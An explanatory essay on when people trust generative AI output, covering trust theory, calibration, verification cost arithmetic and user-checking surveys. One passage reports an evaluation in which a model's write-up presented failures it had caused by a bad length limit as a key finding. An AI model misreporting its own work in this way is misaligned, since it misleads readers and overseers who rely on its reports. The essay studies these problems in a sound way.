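# How people come to trust the output of generative AI: checking, review and responsibility

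## What it means to trust an AI output

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material when a person asks for it. An *output* is whatever it produces, such as an answer, a summary, a draft, a program, or a completed task like a filled-in spreadsheet. Each time people use an output, at work or in private life, they have to decide whether to depend on it. They may check it themselves or ask a colleague to review it. Someone has to take responsibility for the result, and whoever receives it may not learn how it was produced.

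Deciding whether to trust an output is hard because it can read well and be false. Systems that write text use a language model, which developers train on an enormous body of writing by repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next word or fragment of a word. Later training on human ratings and on tasks with known answers makes the model a usable assistant, but it still writes a reply one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Likely sentences are often true because so much of the training text is true. But if that text contained little about a small pump manufacturer, for example, the model can still produce a plausible founding year and a certificate number in the right format. A *hallucination* is a false statement or invented source that an AI system presents as fact.

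Many current systems search the web, read files and run calculations before they reply, which prevents many of these errors. But a system can still misread a page it found, or cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. Polished writing used to be weak evidence that a person had taken care, but it is evidence of very little in an AI output, because the same process produces true and false sentences that read equally smoothly.

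### A ten-page briefing

Take an invented case, with invented numbers. A client asks a consulting firm whether to sign with a new supplier, and an analyst at the firm drafts a ten-page briefing with AI. The draft contains 50 checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could hold against a record and find right or wrong: revenue, delivery times, pending lawsuits, the expiry date of a safety certificate. A manager reviews the briefing and the client receives it. (The sentence the client cares about most, that this supplier is a safe choice, is not one of the 50. It rests on them.)

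*Trust* is a willingness to depend on someone or something when being let down would harm you. *Reliance* is using an output, however you feel about it. *Trustworthiness* means the qualities that would make trust well placed, whether or not anyone trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

Suppose the draft says the certificate expires in 2028, when it actually lapsed last year. The client believes the date and signs, and so trusts and relies on a claim that deserved neither. The analyst doubted the tool's dates but sent the briefing anyway to meet a five o'clock deadline, so he relied on the output without trusting it. The manager, who once had a bad experience with a chatbot, did not trust a paragraph on delivery times and struck it out, although it was entirely correct and trustworthy.

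*Verification* is comparing an output with something independent of it to see whether it is right; the analyst could have looked up the certificate in the issuing body's register. The *verification burden* is the time, attention and motivation that checking takes, in this case for 50 look-ups. *Overreliance* is using a wrong output because one did not check it or did not notice the error. One of its causes is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence or to miss what the machine missed. *Release work* is making an AI-assisted draft defensible before it goes to an outside audience. If the analyst skips this work and passes on pages that only look finished, leaving the manager to check or redo them, the manager has received *workslop*. The manager's review is a form of *oversight*, an arrangement in which a person can examine, correct or stop what an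 AI system produces or does. *Responsibility* lies with the person or organisation that must answer for the briefing and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Once the 2028 date reaches the client, it is *misinformation*, which is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

The three people also trust different things. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, started from 78 texts and found that research on trust in AI often leaves trust undefined. They propose asking who trusts what, and on what basis. The analyst trusts, or does not trust, a piece of software. The client trusts the firm and may not know that software was involved. The manager has to trust that the analyst's trust in the tool is appropriate, which the literature calls "meta-trust".

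### Trust as an attitude that should fit its object

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition of trust in organisational research. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, regardless of whether you can monitor or control that party. This vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts that boss with bad news. People can also cooperate without trust when a threat of punishment removes the risk.

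Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to three perceived qualities. *Ability* is competence in a particular domain, so a good technical analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive, and *integrity* is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The manager can ask whether her analyst can read a set of accounts, whether he would mind if she looked foolish in front of the client, and whether he would admit that he hadn't checked a page. She can ask the first question about the software, but the other two are hard to apply to it, and the 1995 definition of trust covers only parties whom the truster sees as acting with a will of their own.

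Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, apply the idea to machines such as autopilots and plant controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure or self-confidence can therefore lead people to rely on a system more or less than they trust it. Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the task) and purpose (what its designers built it for).

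Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and gave up much of their benefit.

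Lee and See add *resolution* and *specificity* to calibration, which is a coarse target on its own. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is whether the person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the whole system in general. This matters for the briefing because an analyst who trusts "the AI" equally, whether it is summarising a contract he has just supplied or listing a small firm's lawsuits from its training, may have the right level of trust on average and the wrong level for most individual claims.

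This standard seems correct, but it is less clear whether people can meet it. Some of the evidence that Lee and See review conflicts with the idea that users base their trust on a system's track record. In one study, operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose had a high level of faith in it before they had any experience with it. In another, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures under constant reliability, against 18.7% for low scorers, so a general readiness to trust is not the same as carelessness. The machines in this research also tended to do one job repeatedly, which gives an operator some chance to learn how well they do it. A language model gets a different job with each request, and the analyst may never find out which of last month's claims were false.

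In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) analysed 230,576 posts about generative AI on the discussion site Reddit, from November 2022 to June 2025. Trust modestly outweighed distrust throughout, and the most common reason people gave for either was their own experience with the tools. Trust is hard to measure, though. Five annotators labelled a sample of 2,690 posts, and their agreement on whether a post expressed trust, distrust, both or neither was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Software then extended the labels to the remaining posts. Pessianzadeh and colleagues also treat distrust as active suspicion with its own causes, whereas Lee and See treat it as the low end of the same scale as trust. Reddit users are not the general public, and their posts show how they feel about a tool, not whether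 they checked its last answer before using it.

### Trust as something people achieve

Another tradition studies trust through what people do in front of one another. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on years of ethnographic fieldwork, or close observation of people at work, in breast cancer screening and treatment. Its central concept is the *account*, anything that makes a person's reasoning visible to others, from a written form to a passing remark. Colleagues give accounts, and demand them when something looks odd. In doing so they keep producing evidence that they deserve trust, which is never permanently settled.

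In a British screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. The first records whether to recall the woman for further tests and adds a few words, such as "new". The second reads this and adds a comment, such as "BT I think, HRT related". The first radiologist writes for someone who knows how to read a mammogram and can therefore see what the note implies and argue with it. An outsider would understand little of these notes. The form also records who decided what, in case questions arise later.

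The researchers then watched radiologists use prototype software that its designers meant as a substitute for the first reader. It marked suspicious areas on the image but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to supply them. One dismissed a row of markers because they were "all on innocent things"; another had noticed that the computer often marked flaws along the edge of the film. Procter and colleagues call this half of an accounting pair, an assertion without an explanation. The first reader's note saved the second reader work, whereas the marked-up image created more. Users came to know the machine's habits by watching its behaviour, but they did not know how it worked. In a shorter paper, *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (2020), the same researchers warn that such home-made explanations can mislead.

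The software never entered regular use, partly, according to Procter and colleagues, because it did not give reasons for its output. Its many false alarms are an obvious alternative explanation, but Procter and colleagues think even a more accurate system would need to explain its output. Performance varies with the type of lesion, the data and the setting, and it can drift over time, all of which is hard to spot without explanations. Good monitoring might solve that problem. They also argue that clinicians need material to justify their decisions to colleagues and to the organisation. Monitoring would not provide this, because evidence that a system is usually right is not enough to justify a radiologist's decision to recall a particular patient.

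If the manager asks the analyst where the 2028 date comes from and he answers "the certifier's register, I looked on Tuesday", she has a source she can check. If he answers that the AI produced it, she has the date but no reason to believe it. Unlike the screening prototype, generative AI will produce fluent reasons on request, at any length, a difference the fieldwork could not cover. But those reasons are also AI output and may contain hallucinations, so someone has to verify them before they can support anything.

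So the two traditions disagree about a highly reliable tool. Lee and See would consider high trust in it appropriate, while Procter and colleagues would say its users still owe one another an explanation. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) go further and argue that trustworthiness is a relation that people do or experience, not a property systems can have. They argue that people trust whole assemblages of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms. That is a fair description of the client, who is trusting a firm. It seems to go too far for single outputs, because whether the certificate has lapsed doesn't depend on the relations between the people who read the date.

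### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would object to the phrase "trusting an AI output". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier held that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can only end in disappointment. A person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed them. On this view, trust is reliance plus something else, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes the main proposals for what that is. Baier's was reliance on the other person's goodwill. Russell Hardin's was the belief that the other person's interests include one's own. A third is that trusting people involves holding that they ought to do something, not just predicting that they will.

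Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. They can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But they cannot sensibly feel betrayed by it or ascribe goodwill or commitment to it, since it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan had narrow, single-purpose systems in mind, but the argument depends on motive and responsibility, so greater skill alone does not refute it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) similarly concludes that so-called trust in medical systems is only trust in their developers. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see the software as human.

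Nguyen gives the main reply in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, arguing that another form of trust consists in no longer asking whether a thing will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar follows it without question. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes this kind of trust as an open pipeline into the mind, efficient and dangerous for the same reason, and suggests that it may explain why people speak of being betrayed by objects. Mark Coeckelbergh offers a weaker defence, arguing that machines that appear to us as social others can attract a "quasi trust". Ryan answers that this trust is misplaced and risks deceiving users about what AI can do and blurring the responsibility of the companies behind it.

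Much of this disagreement is about what the word "trust" means, and both sides are partly right. Nguyen's sense fits what happens to the analyst around claim 30, when he stops wondering about the dates. It also shows that checking and trusting are in tension. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether someone who monitors another person past a certain point still trusts them. On Nguyen's account, a person who verifies every claim has not trusted the output, and there is nothing wrong with that.

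Ryan's side is right about who is accountable. Lee and See report an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when people believed they were dealing with a machine. The experimenters suggest that people see responsibility as shared with a human partner, but as wholly their own when the partner is a machine. If the certificate has lapsed, the client may well be angry with the software but will complain to the firm.

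## Why an accuracy rate does not settle the matter

Suppose a careful test found that 99% of the tool's claims were accurate (another invented number). That rate would not settle whether the manager should forward the ten-page supplier briefing unread, because it describes a large batch of claims and she has to decide about particular ones. The briefing contains 50 claims, so small risks add up. Some errors would harm the client far more than others, and many are hard to see. The test may also have used a different kind of task. These arguments differ in strength, and the case for relying on the rate is better than people who worry about AI tend to admit.

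### One claim and the average

An average is some evidence about a single case, though people sometimes state the first argument as if it were none. If the manager knew only that a claim had been drawn at random from the kind in the test, she should be 99% confident in it. But she also knows that the certificate date concerns a small company that few people have written about, whereas the summary of the draft contract comes from a document that the analyst supplied. The tool could be right 99.9% of the time on easy claims and only 80% on hard ones, and its overall rate would still be 99% if about one claim in 22 were hard.

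It would help if the tool attached a reliable warning to each doubtful claim. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) explains why this is difficult by distinguishing calibration from discrimination. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right three times in four could attach "75%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the label would not help anyone find the wrong answers.

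In the paper's example, a system with a well-calibrated confidence signal has an error rate of 25%, and its developers want to cut this to 5% by withholding the least confident answers. To do so, they have to discard more than half of the valid answers. Out of 100 questions, the user would get at most 37 right answers, about two wrong ones, and no answer to the other 61 or so. The paper also quotes a 2024 result in which a confidence signal scored 0.79 on average across 30 combinations of model and task, where 1 means separating right answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 is guessing. Given one right answer and one wrong one, that signal would rank the right one higher roughly four times in five.

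Researchers are working on better signals of error. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to flag likely errors from 15 indicators computed as a model writes its answer. Some of these indicators measure how typical each fragment of text is of what a larger "expert" model would have written. The new indicators improved detection most in medical questions and a programming task, but results in mathematics were mixed, and a detector trained in one field only sometimes worked in another. The expert model can itself be wrong, so a mistake that both models tend to make would presumably look normal. The manager can use such signals to decide where to look first, but for now an unflagged claim is only somewhat safer than a flagged one.

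### Fifty claims

A tool that is right about 99% of claims can still produce many briefings that contain an error. If a briefing makes 50 claims and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. At 95% accuracy the chance is 92%, and at 99.9% it is 5%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because errors often have a common cause. If the software misreads one table and takes thousands for millions, every figure that depends on the table will be wrong. Suppose the 50 claims come in ten groups of five, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The average number of errors stays the same, but they fall in fewer briefings:

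| Accuracy per claim | Average errors per briefing | Chance of at least one error, if independent | Chance of at least one error, if in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 92% | 40% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |

Clustering therefore weakens the argument from adding up, though a briefing that does go wrong now has at least five errors in it.

Errors can also cluster by subject, which is less reassuring. Suppose nine in ten briefings cover well-known firms, on which the tool is 99.9% accurate, and the tenth covers an obscure firm, on which it is 90.9% accurate. The average accuracy is still 99%, and the average chance that a briefing contains at least one error drops to about 14%. But for the briefing on the obscure firm, that chance is 99%, and such a briefing contains four or five errors on average. A manager who knows only the tool's average accuracy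 cannot tell that this briefing is less reliable than the others.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A human analyst who gets 98% of claims right will make at least one mistake in 64% of such briefings. If the alternative to the tool is that analyst, the accuracy rates show that the firm should let the tool write the draft, other things being equal, but they don't settle whether anyone should check it.

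### Errors that cost more, and errors that read well

An accuracy rate counts every error equally. A wrong headcount for the supplier would embarrass the firm, but a wrong expiry date on a certificate could leave the client with parts it cannot legally use. If two tools both scored 99%, but one got headcounts wrong and the other got expiry dates wrong, nobody would consider them equally safe. Even in medicine, test designers often ignore this difference. Ermilova and colleagues, for example, treat all inaccuracies as equally important in their main analysis and propose weighting errors by clinical significance as a next step.

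How visible an error is matters as much as its consequences. A garbled sentence does little harm because the reader stops at it. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, gets a confident explanation with precedents, skims it and sends an email based on it. Stein argues that such a user doesn't know what a sound answer would look like and sees no sign that something has gone wrong. The essay, whose byline also credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, offers no data of its own, but experiments support the idea that readers judge answers by their surface features.

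In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. They computed a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The 301 participants read each question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They saw either multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, or trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

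The size of the overestimate should be treated with some caution. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Current systems do much better on such questions, which leaves less room for overestimating them. The choice of questions less easily explains why people had difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. The second experiment suggests that this difficulty arose at least partly because the usual explanations did not convey the model's internal confidence. When the researchers changed the wording to match that confidence, with hedged language for doubtful answers, both gaps narrowed.

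Later work mostly agrees. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were worse at recognising errors in more plausible and fluent answers, and phrases like "I am sure" raised their trust. The effect of length is less simple than the earlier study suggests. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people judged medium-length AI answers most accurately, reaching 81% when those answers were also correct. Long answers had no comparable advantage over short ones. People judged answers less accurately when the AI was wrong.

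Asking the tool how sure it is does not solve the problem either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a test in which models gave their confidence in each of the four options to a question, which should add up to about 100%. When the options were presented as the user's answers, the totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243%. When they were presented as the model's own answers, the totals rose to between 198% and 315%. The effect varied and was small in one model, Qwen3 30B. Still, when an analyst asks "are you sure about 2028?" in the same conversation, the model is judging its own answer, which is when models tend to be most overconfident.

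### Test scores and real work

The 99% accuracy rate discussed so far is for the kind of claim the briefing makes. Published rates are rarely measured on the buyer's own kind of task. They usually come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks that developers and outside researchers use to score AI models, so buyers have to guess how well the score applies to their own work.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure this gap. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

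In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the then-leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 65% each, meaning that their outputs met 65% of the items on the checklist for human work. They count this as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. The items the models missed also tended to be the harder ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Its write-up then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have looked clear and rather interesting to a reader who did not know about the limit.

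The earlier round of Epoch's test used only 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and a model's standing can change with the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it did badly in software engineering. The ranking of two good models seems to depend on whose work the testers sample. Even a single index can hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

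How testers connect a model to a test also affects its score, sometimes more than the choice of model does. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard test software and 99.9% with another setup, and OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. An office that uses the model through its own software may get either result, or neither.

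Benchmarks are still useful. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three that try to imitate paid digital work, and they expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they caution that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The supplier briefing, by contrast, starts with a vague request from a client, and part of the job is finding out that the certificate matters. An answer that is correct in general can also be wrong for the place where someone uses it.

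### What users in one study took into account

Ordinary users seem to know much of this already. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school about when they trust AI. Participants repeatedly cited capability and accuracy as reasons for confidence, but how much these counted depended on the task, the consequences of an error and how the output could be checked. One participant saw little need for factual accuracy in made-up stories but was far more sceptical of AI-generated news. Another used AI drafts for low-stakes work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. A third was more confident in important information when it came with references to look up afterwards.

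The interviews lasted about ten minutes each, a single researcher coded them, and people may have overstated their own caution. A survey of 934 adults in the same study gives the interview findings some support. Lai and colleagues used it to build a ten-item questionnaire, and the answers fell into three groups: trust based on performance, trust based on warmth and care, and trust that depends on explanations and sources. With the other two held constant, people who scored higher on the third used AI less often and for fewer purposes. This is a correlation, and the survey did not test whether those people made fewer mistakes, but it fits the interviews, in which some people cut back their use when they could not check an answer.

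### When a track record is enough

Hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator's answers. An accountant who redid its multiplication on paper would be wasting her time. She probably could not explain its circuits to a client, but she trusts it because it has always worked. If an AI tool has an equally good record on a task, it is fair to ask why anyone should demand more of it.

Arithmetic can strongly support this view. Suppose a tool makes one error in a million claims and each claim takes two minutes to check. Finding one error would take about 33,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work, and few errors in a briefing would justify that much work.

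Checking can do harm. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, a reviewer working on her own is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tool will be right and the reviewer wrong on 4.95% of claims (0.99 × 0.05), and the reverse will be true on 0.95% (0.01 × 0.95). So when they disagree, the tool is right about five times in six. A reviewer who always overrules it will make the briefing worse, as the manager did when she struck out the correct paragraph on delivery times. Procter and colleagues, who studied the radiologists, argue that being usually right is not enough to justify a particular decision to a colleague. But saying "I used a calculator" is enough to justify the result of a multiplication.

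This argument seems correct within its limits, and it already applies to some AI work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A tool that succeeds most of the time is far less reliable than a calculator, but someone who sees a bad chart can ask for another. The argument against checking also assumes that the reviewer has only her own judgement to rely on. If she looks up the certificate in the issuing body's register, which is more reliable than either her or the tool, a disagreement probably means that the tool is wrong.

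How much trust a good record justifies depends partly on how similar the new case is to the past ones. A calculator follows the same procedure for every pair of numbers, so its past sums are strong evidence about the next one. A language model's reliability varies with the subject and even the wording of the request, so a good record on large listed companies is weak evidence that it will be accurate about a small pump manufacturer. If an assistant uses a calculator program to add figures, the arithmetic is as reliable as the program, but the assistant may still have picked the wrong figures.

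A track record also requires somebody to find out when the tool was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded participants 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, although Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive.

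These were tricky questions, and the researchers had instructed the assistants to argue for an assigned answer, so the percentages will not apply to ordinary use. But the analyst is in a similar position in one respect. If nobody tells him which of last month's claims were false, his past use of the tool does not show him how reliable it is. His trust may not come from experience at all, since reliance in these experiments started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

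Even with feedback, a short run of successes is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. One participant in the study abandoned a correct answer after talking to an assistant that had been right four times in a row. A tool that is right 47% of the time will be right four times in a row about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that a tool is at least 99% accurate, a user would need to check about 300 outputs and find no errors. For 99.9%, the number is about 3,000. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Epoch's October results covered Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and its November results covered their successors, which may be better on average but worse at the user's task.

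People also tend to check less as errors become rarer, so a record with no errors may partly reflect a lack of checking. A firm can avoid this by continuing to check a random sample.

In the briefing, nobody needs to redo a currency conversion that the software ran as a calculation, although someone might ask where the original amount came from. If the analyst extracts the same fields from the same standard form every week, checking a few hundred forms could justify skipping the check for that job too. The expiry date is worth checking because the tool has no track record with this supplier's certificates, a mistake would be expensive, and looking it up in the register takes two minutes.

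## Deciding what to check

Checking all 50 claims in the supplier briefing would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each. The analyst has until five o'clock, so he has to choose which ones to check. The certificate date is an easy choice, but most of the other claims are harder to decide about, and it helps to compare how long a check takes with how much loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a check pays

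Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it would avoid, and *c* the cost of the check. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

The briefing includes the supplier's price, which would cost the client $20,000 if it were wrong, and a background remark about when the supplier moved to its present factory, where a mistake would cost about $50. These numbers are again invented. Each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a check would catch nine errors in ten and take ten minutes of the analyst's time, worth $10. Checking the price saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $360 on average, while checking the remark saves 90 cents. The analyst should check the price and skip the remark, although the two are equally likely to be wrong. With these values of p, d and c, a check is worth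 making if the mistake would cost more than about $556.

The analyst can estimate L by thinking about the client's business, but he has much less evidence for p. Suppose p is actually 2%, but after a few good months with the tool he is convinced that it is 0.02%, a hundred times lower.

| Claim | Loss if wrong | Cost of check | Average saving if p is 2% | Average saving if p is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
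| Price | $20,000 | $10 | $360 | $3.60 |
| Background remark | $50 | $10 | $0.90 | under 1 cent |

He now thinks checking the price would save $3.60, so he skips the check. This actually loses him $350 on average, after subtracting the cost of the check. His decision about the remark does not change.

The opposite mistake is much cheaper. If p is 0.02% and he checks the price anyway, he wastes at most $10. So when he is unsure about p, he should lean towards checking claims that would be expensive to get wrong. Even if he thinks there is only a 1 in 50 chance that p is 2% rather than 0.02%, his average estimate is about 0.06%, and the check saves $10.73 on average, slightly more than it costs.

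The formula leaves out the harm a check does when it raises a false alarm, as when the manager struck out a correct paragraph. That harm should count against checking. The formula also leaves out that c depends on what else the analyst would do with the ten minutes, so it rises as the deadline approaches.

L also depends on whose losses are counted. A wrong price may lead only to an awkward conversation for the analyst, but it costs the client $20,000. If the analyst counts only his own losses, he may skip a check that everyone else would want him to make. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that the burden of checking then often falls on whoever receives the work.

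### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. In it, 70% said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Respondents then answered an open question about whether, why and how they checked AI output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or not at all. The question followed two others about AI mistakes, which may have prompted cautious answers. Not everyone used "always" literally, either. One respondent wrote, "I always check if I'm not sure."

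The reasons people gave fit the formula fairly well. Some were about L: people checked work that would go to a client or could make them look stupid, and skipped checking when they used AI only for entertainment. Others were about p: some respondents had received references that did not exist, while others found the tool usually accurate or trusted it because, they said, it has access to the whole internet. People also mentioned the effort of checking. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

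Some of these reasons are better than others. Skipping unimportant claims is sensible. Trusting a system because it has internet access is not, since it can misread the pages it finds. One respondent checked at first but stopped after using the system for longer, which is reasonable only if the early checks were numerous and thorough.

Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not check an output whose only errors are hard to spot. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and 50 of the 1,000 look odd, including five of the wrong ones. An odd-looking claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, so it makes sense to start there. But the other 950 claims contain 15 errors, a rate of about 1.6%. If the supplier's price is among them, checking it still saves about $284 on average, so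 a claim that looks fine may also be worth checking if an error in it would be expensive.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot and checking its answers. The 153 participants, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, rated their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". About 37% agreed with the first statement and 67% with the second, and the correlation between the two was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae suggests that checking is a routine, like proofreading, which people keep up whether or not they trust the tool.

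That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the correlation alone. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and the noise in single answers pulls a correlation towards zero. If 60% of the variation in each answer reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise, a true correlation of −0.30 would show up as −0.18. Five participants also gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without them it was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. So the survey is good evidence against a strong link between general trust and reported checking, but a modest one could easily exist.

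The formula gives another reason to expect a weak link between trust and checking, because trust mostly affects a person's estimate of p, while the decision to check also depends on L and c. Someone can trust a chatbot and still check a number that goes into an exam answer. Of Pyae's participants, 68% said they always verified factual content and 52% said they always verified numbers, compared with 37% for creative ideas.

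Trust in AI for a particular task may matter more than trust in AI generally. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Critical thinking here included setting goals and rewording requests as well as checking output, and 114 of the 319 participants described comparing output with outside sources.

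The more confident people were that AI could do the task, the less likely they were to report critical thinking. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting it, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. People reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the output. General trust in AI was not linked to critical thinking once the analysis included these task-by-task ratings. This fits Pyae's result and Lee and See's older point that people can trust a particular function or a whole system.

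None of this shows that people check too little. If AI is better at the tasks where people are confident in it, p is lower there, and they should check less. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were right, and they found a correlation without establishing its cause. The reasons people gave for not thinking critically are more worrying. Forty-four participants mentioned a lack of time, including a salesperson who used AI to meet a daily quota and could lose the job by missing it. Eleven said thinking critically was not part of their job; one of them wrote marketing copy that another team was supposed to verify. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting the output, for example because they did not know the subject. For them d is low, so they may find few of the errors even if they check carefully.

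### What people do when someone records it

Surveys can overstate how much people check, because people like to appear careful. Records of behaviour avoid this problem and show much less checking.

Google's AI Overviews, machine-written summaries on its results pages, cite sources that users can open. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18% of searches by a panel of users produced an overview, and that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The data are observational, so the overviews may not have caused the difference. Google may show them more often for questions that a sentence or two can answer.

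The 1% click rate and the 75% in the survey by Kelley and colleagues can both be accurate, because the first is a share of visits and the second is a share of people. If three-quarters of users sometimes check, and each of them opens a source once in 75 visits, the overall rate is 1%. Many searches are also for things like a film's running time, which don't need checking, and some people check by opening another website. Still, the click rate suggests that "I check" often describes something people do occasionally.

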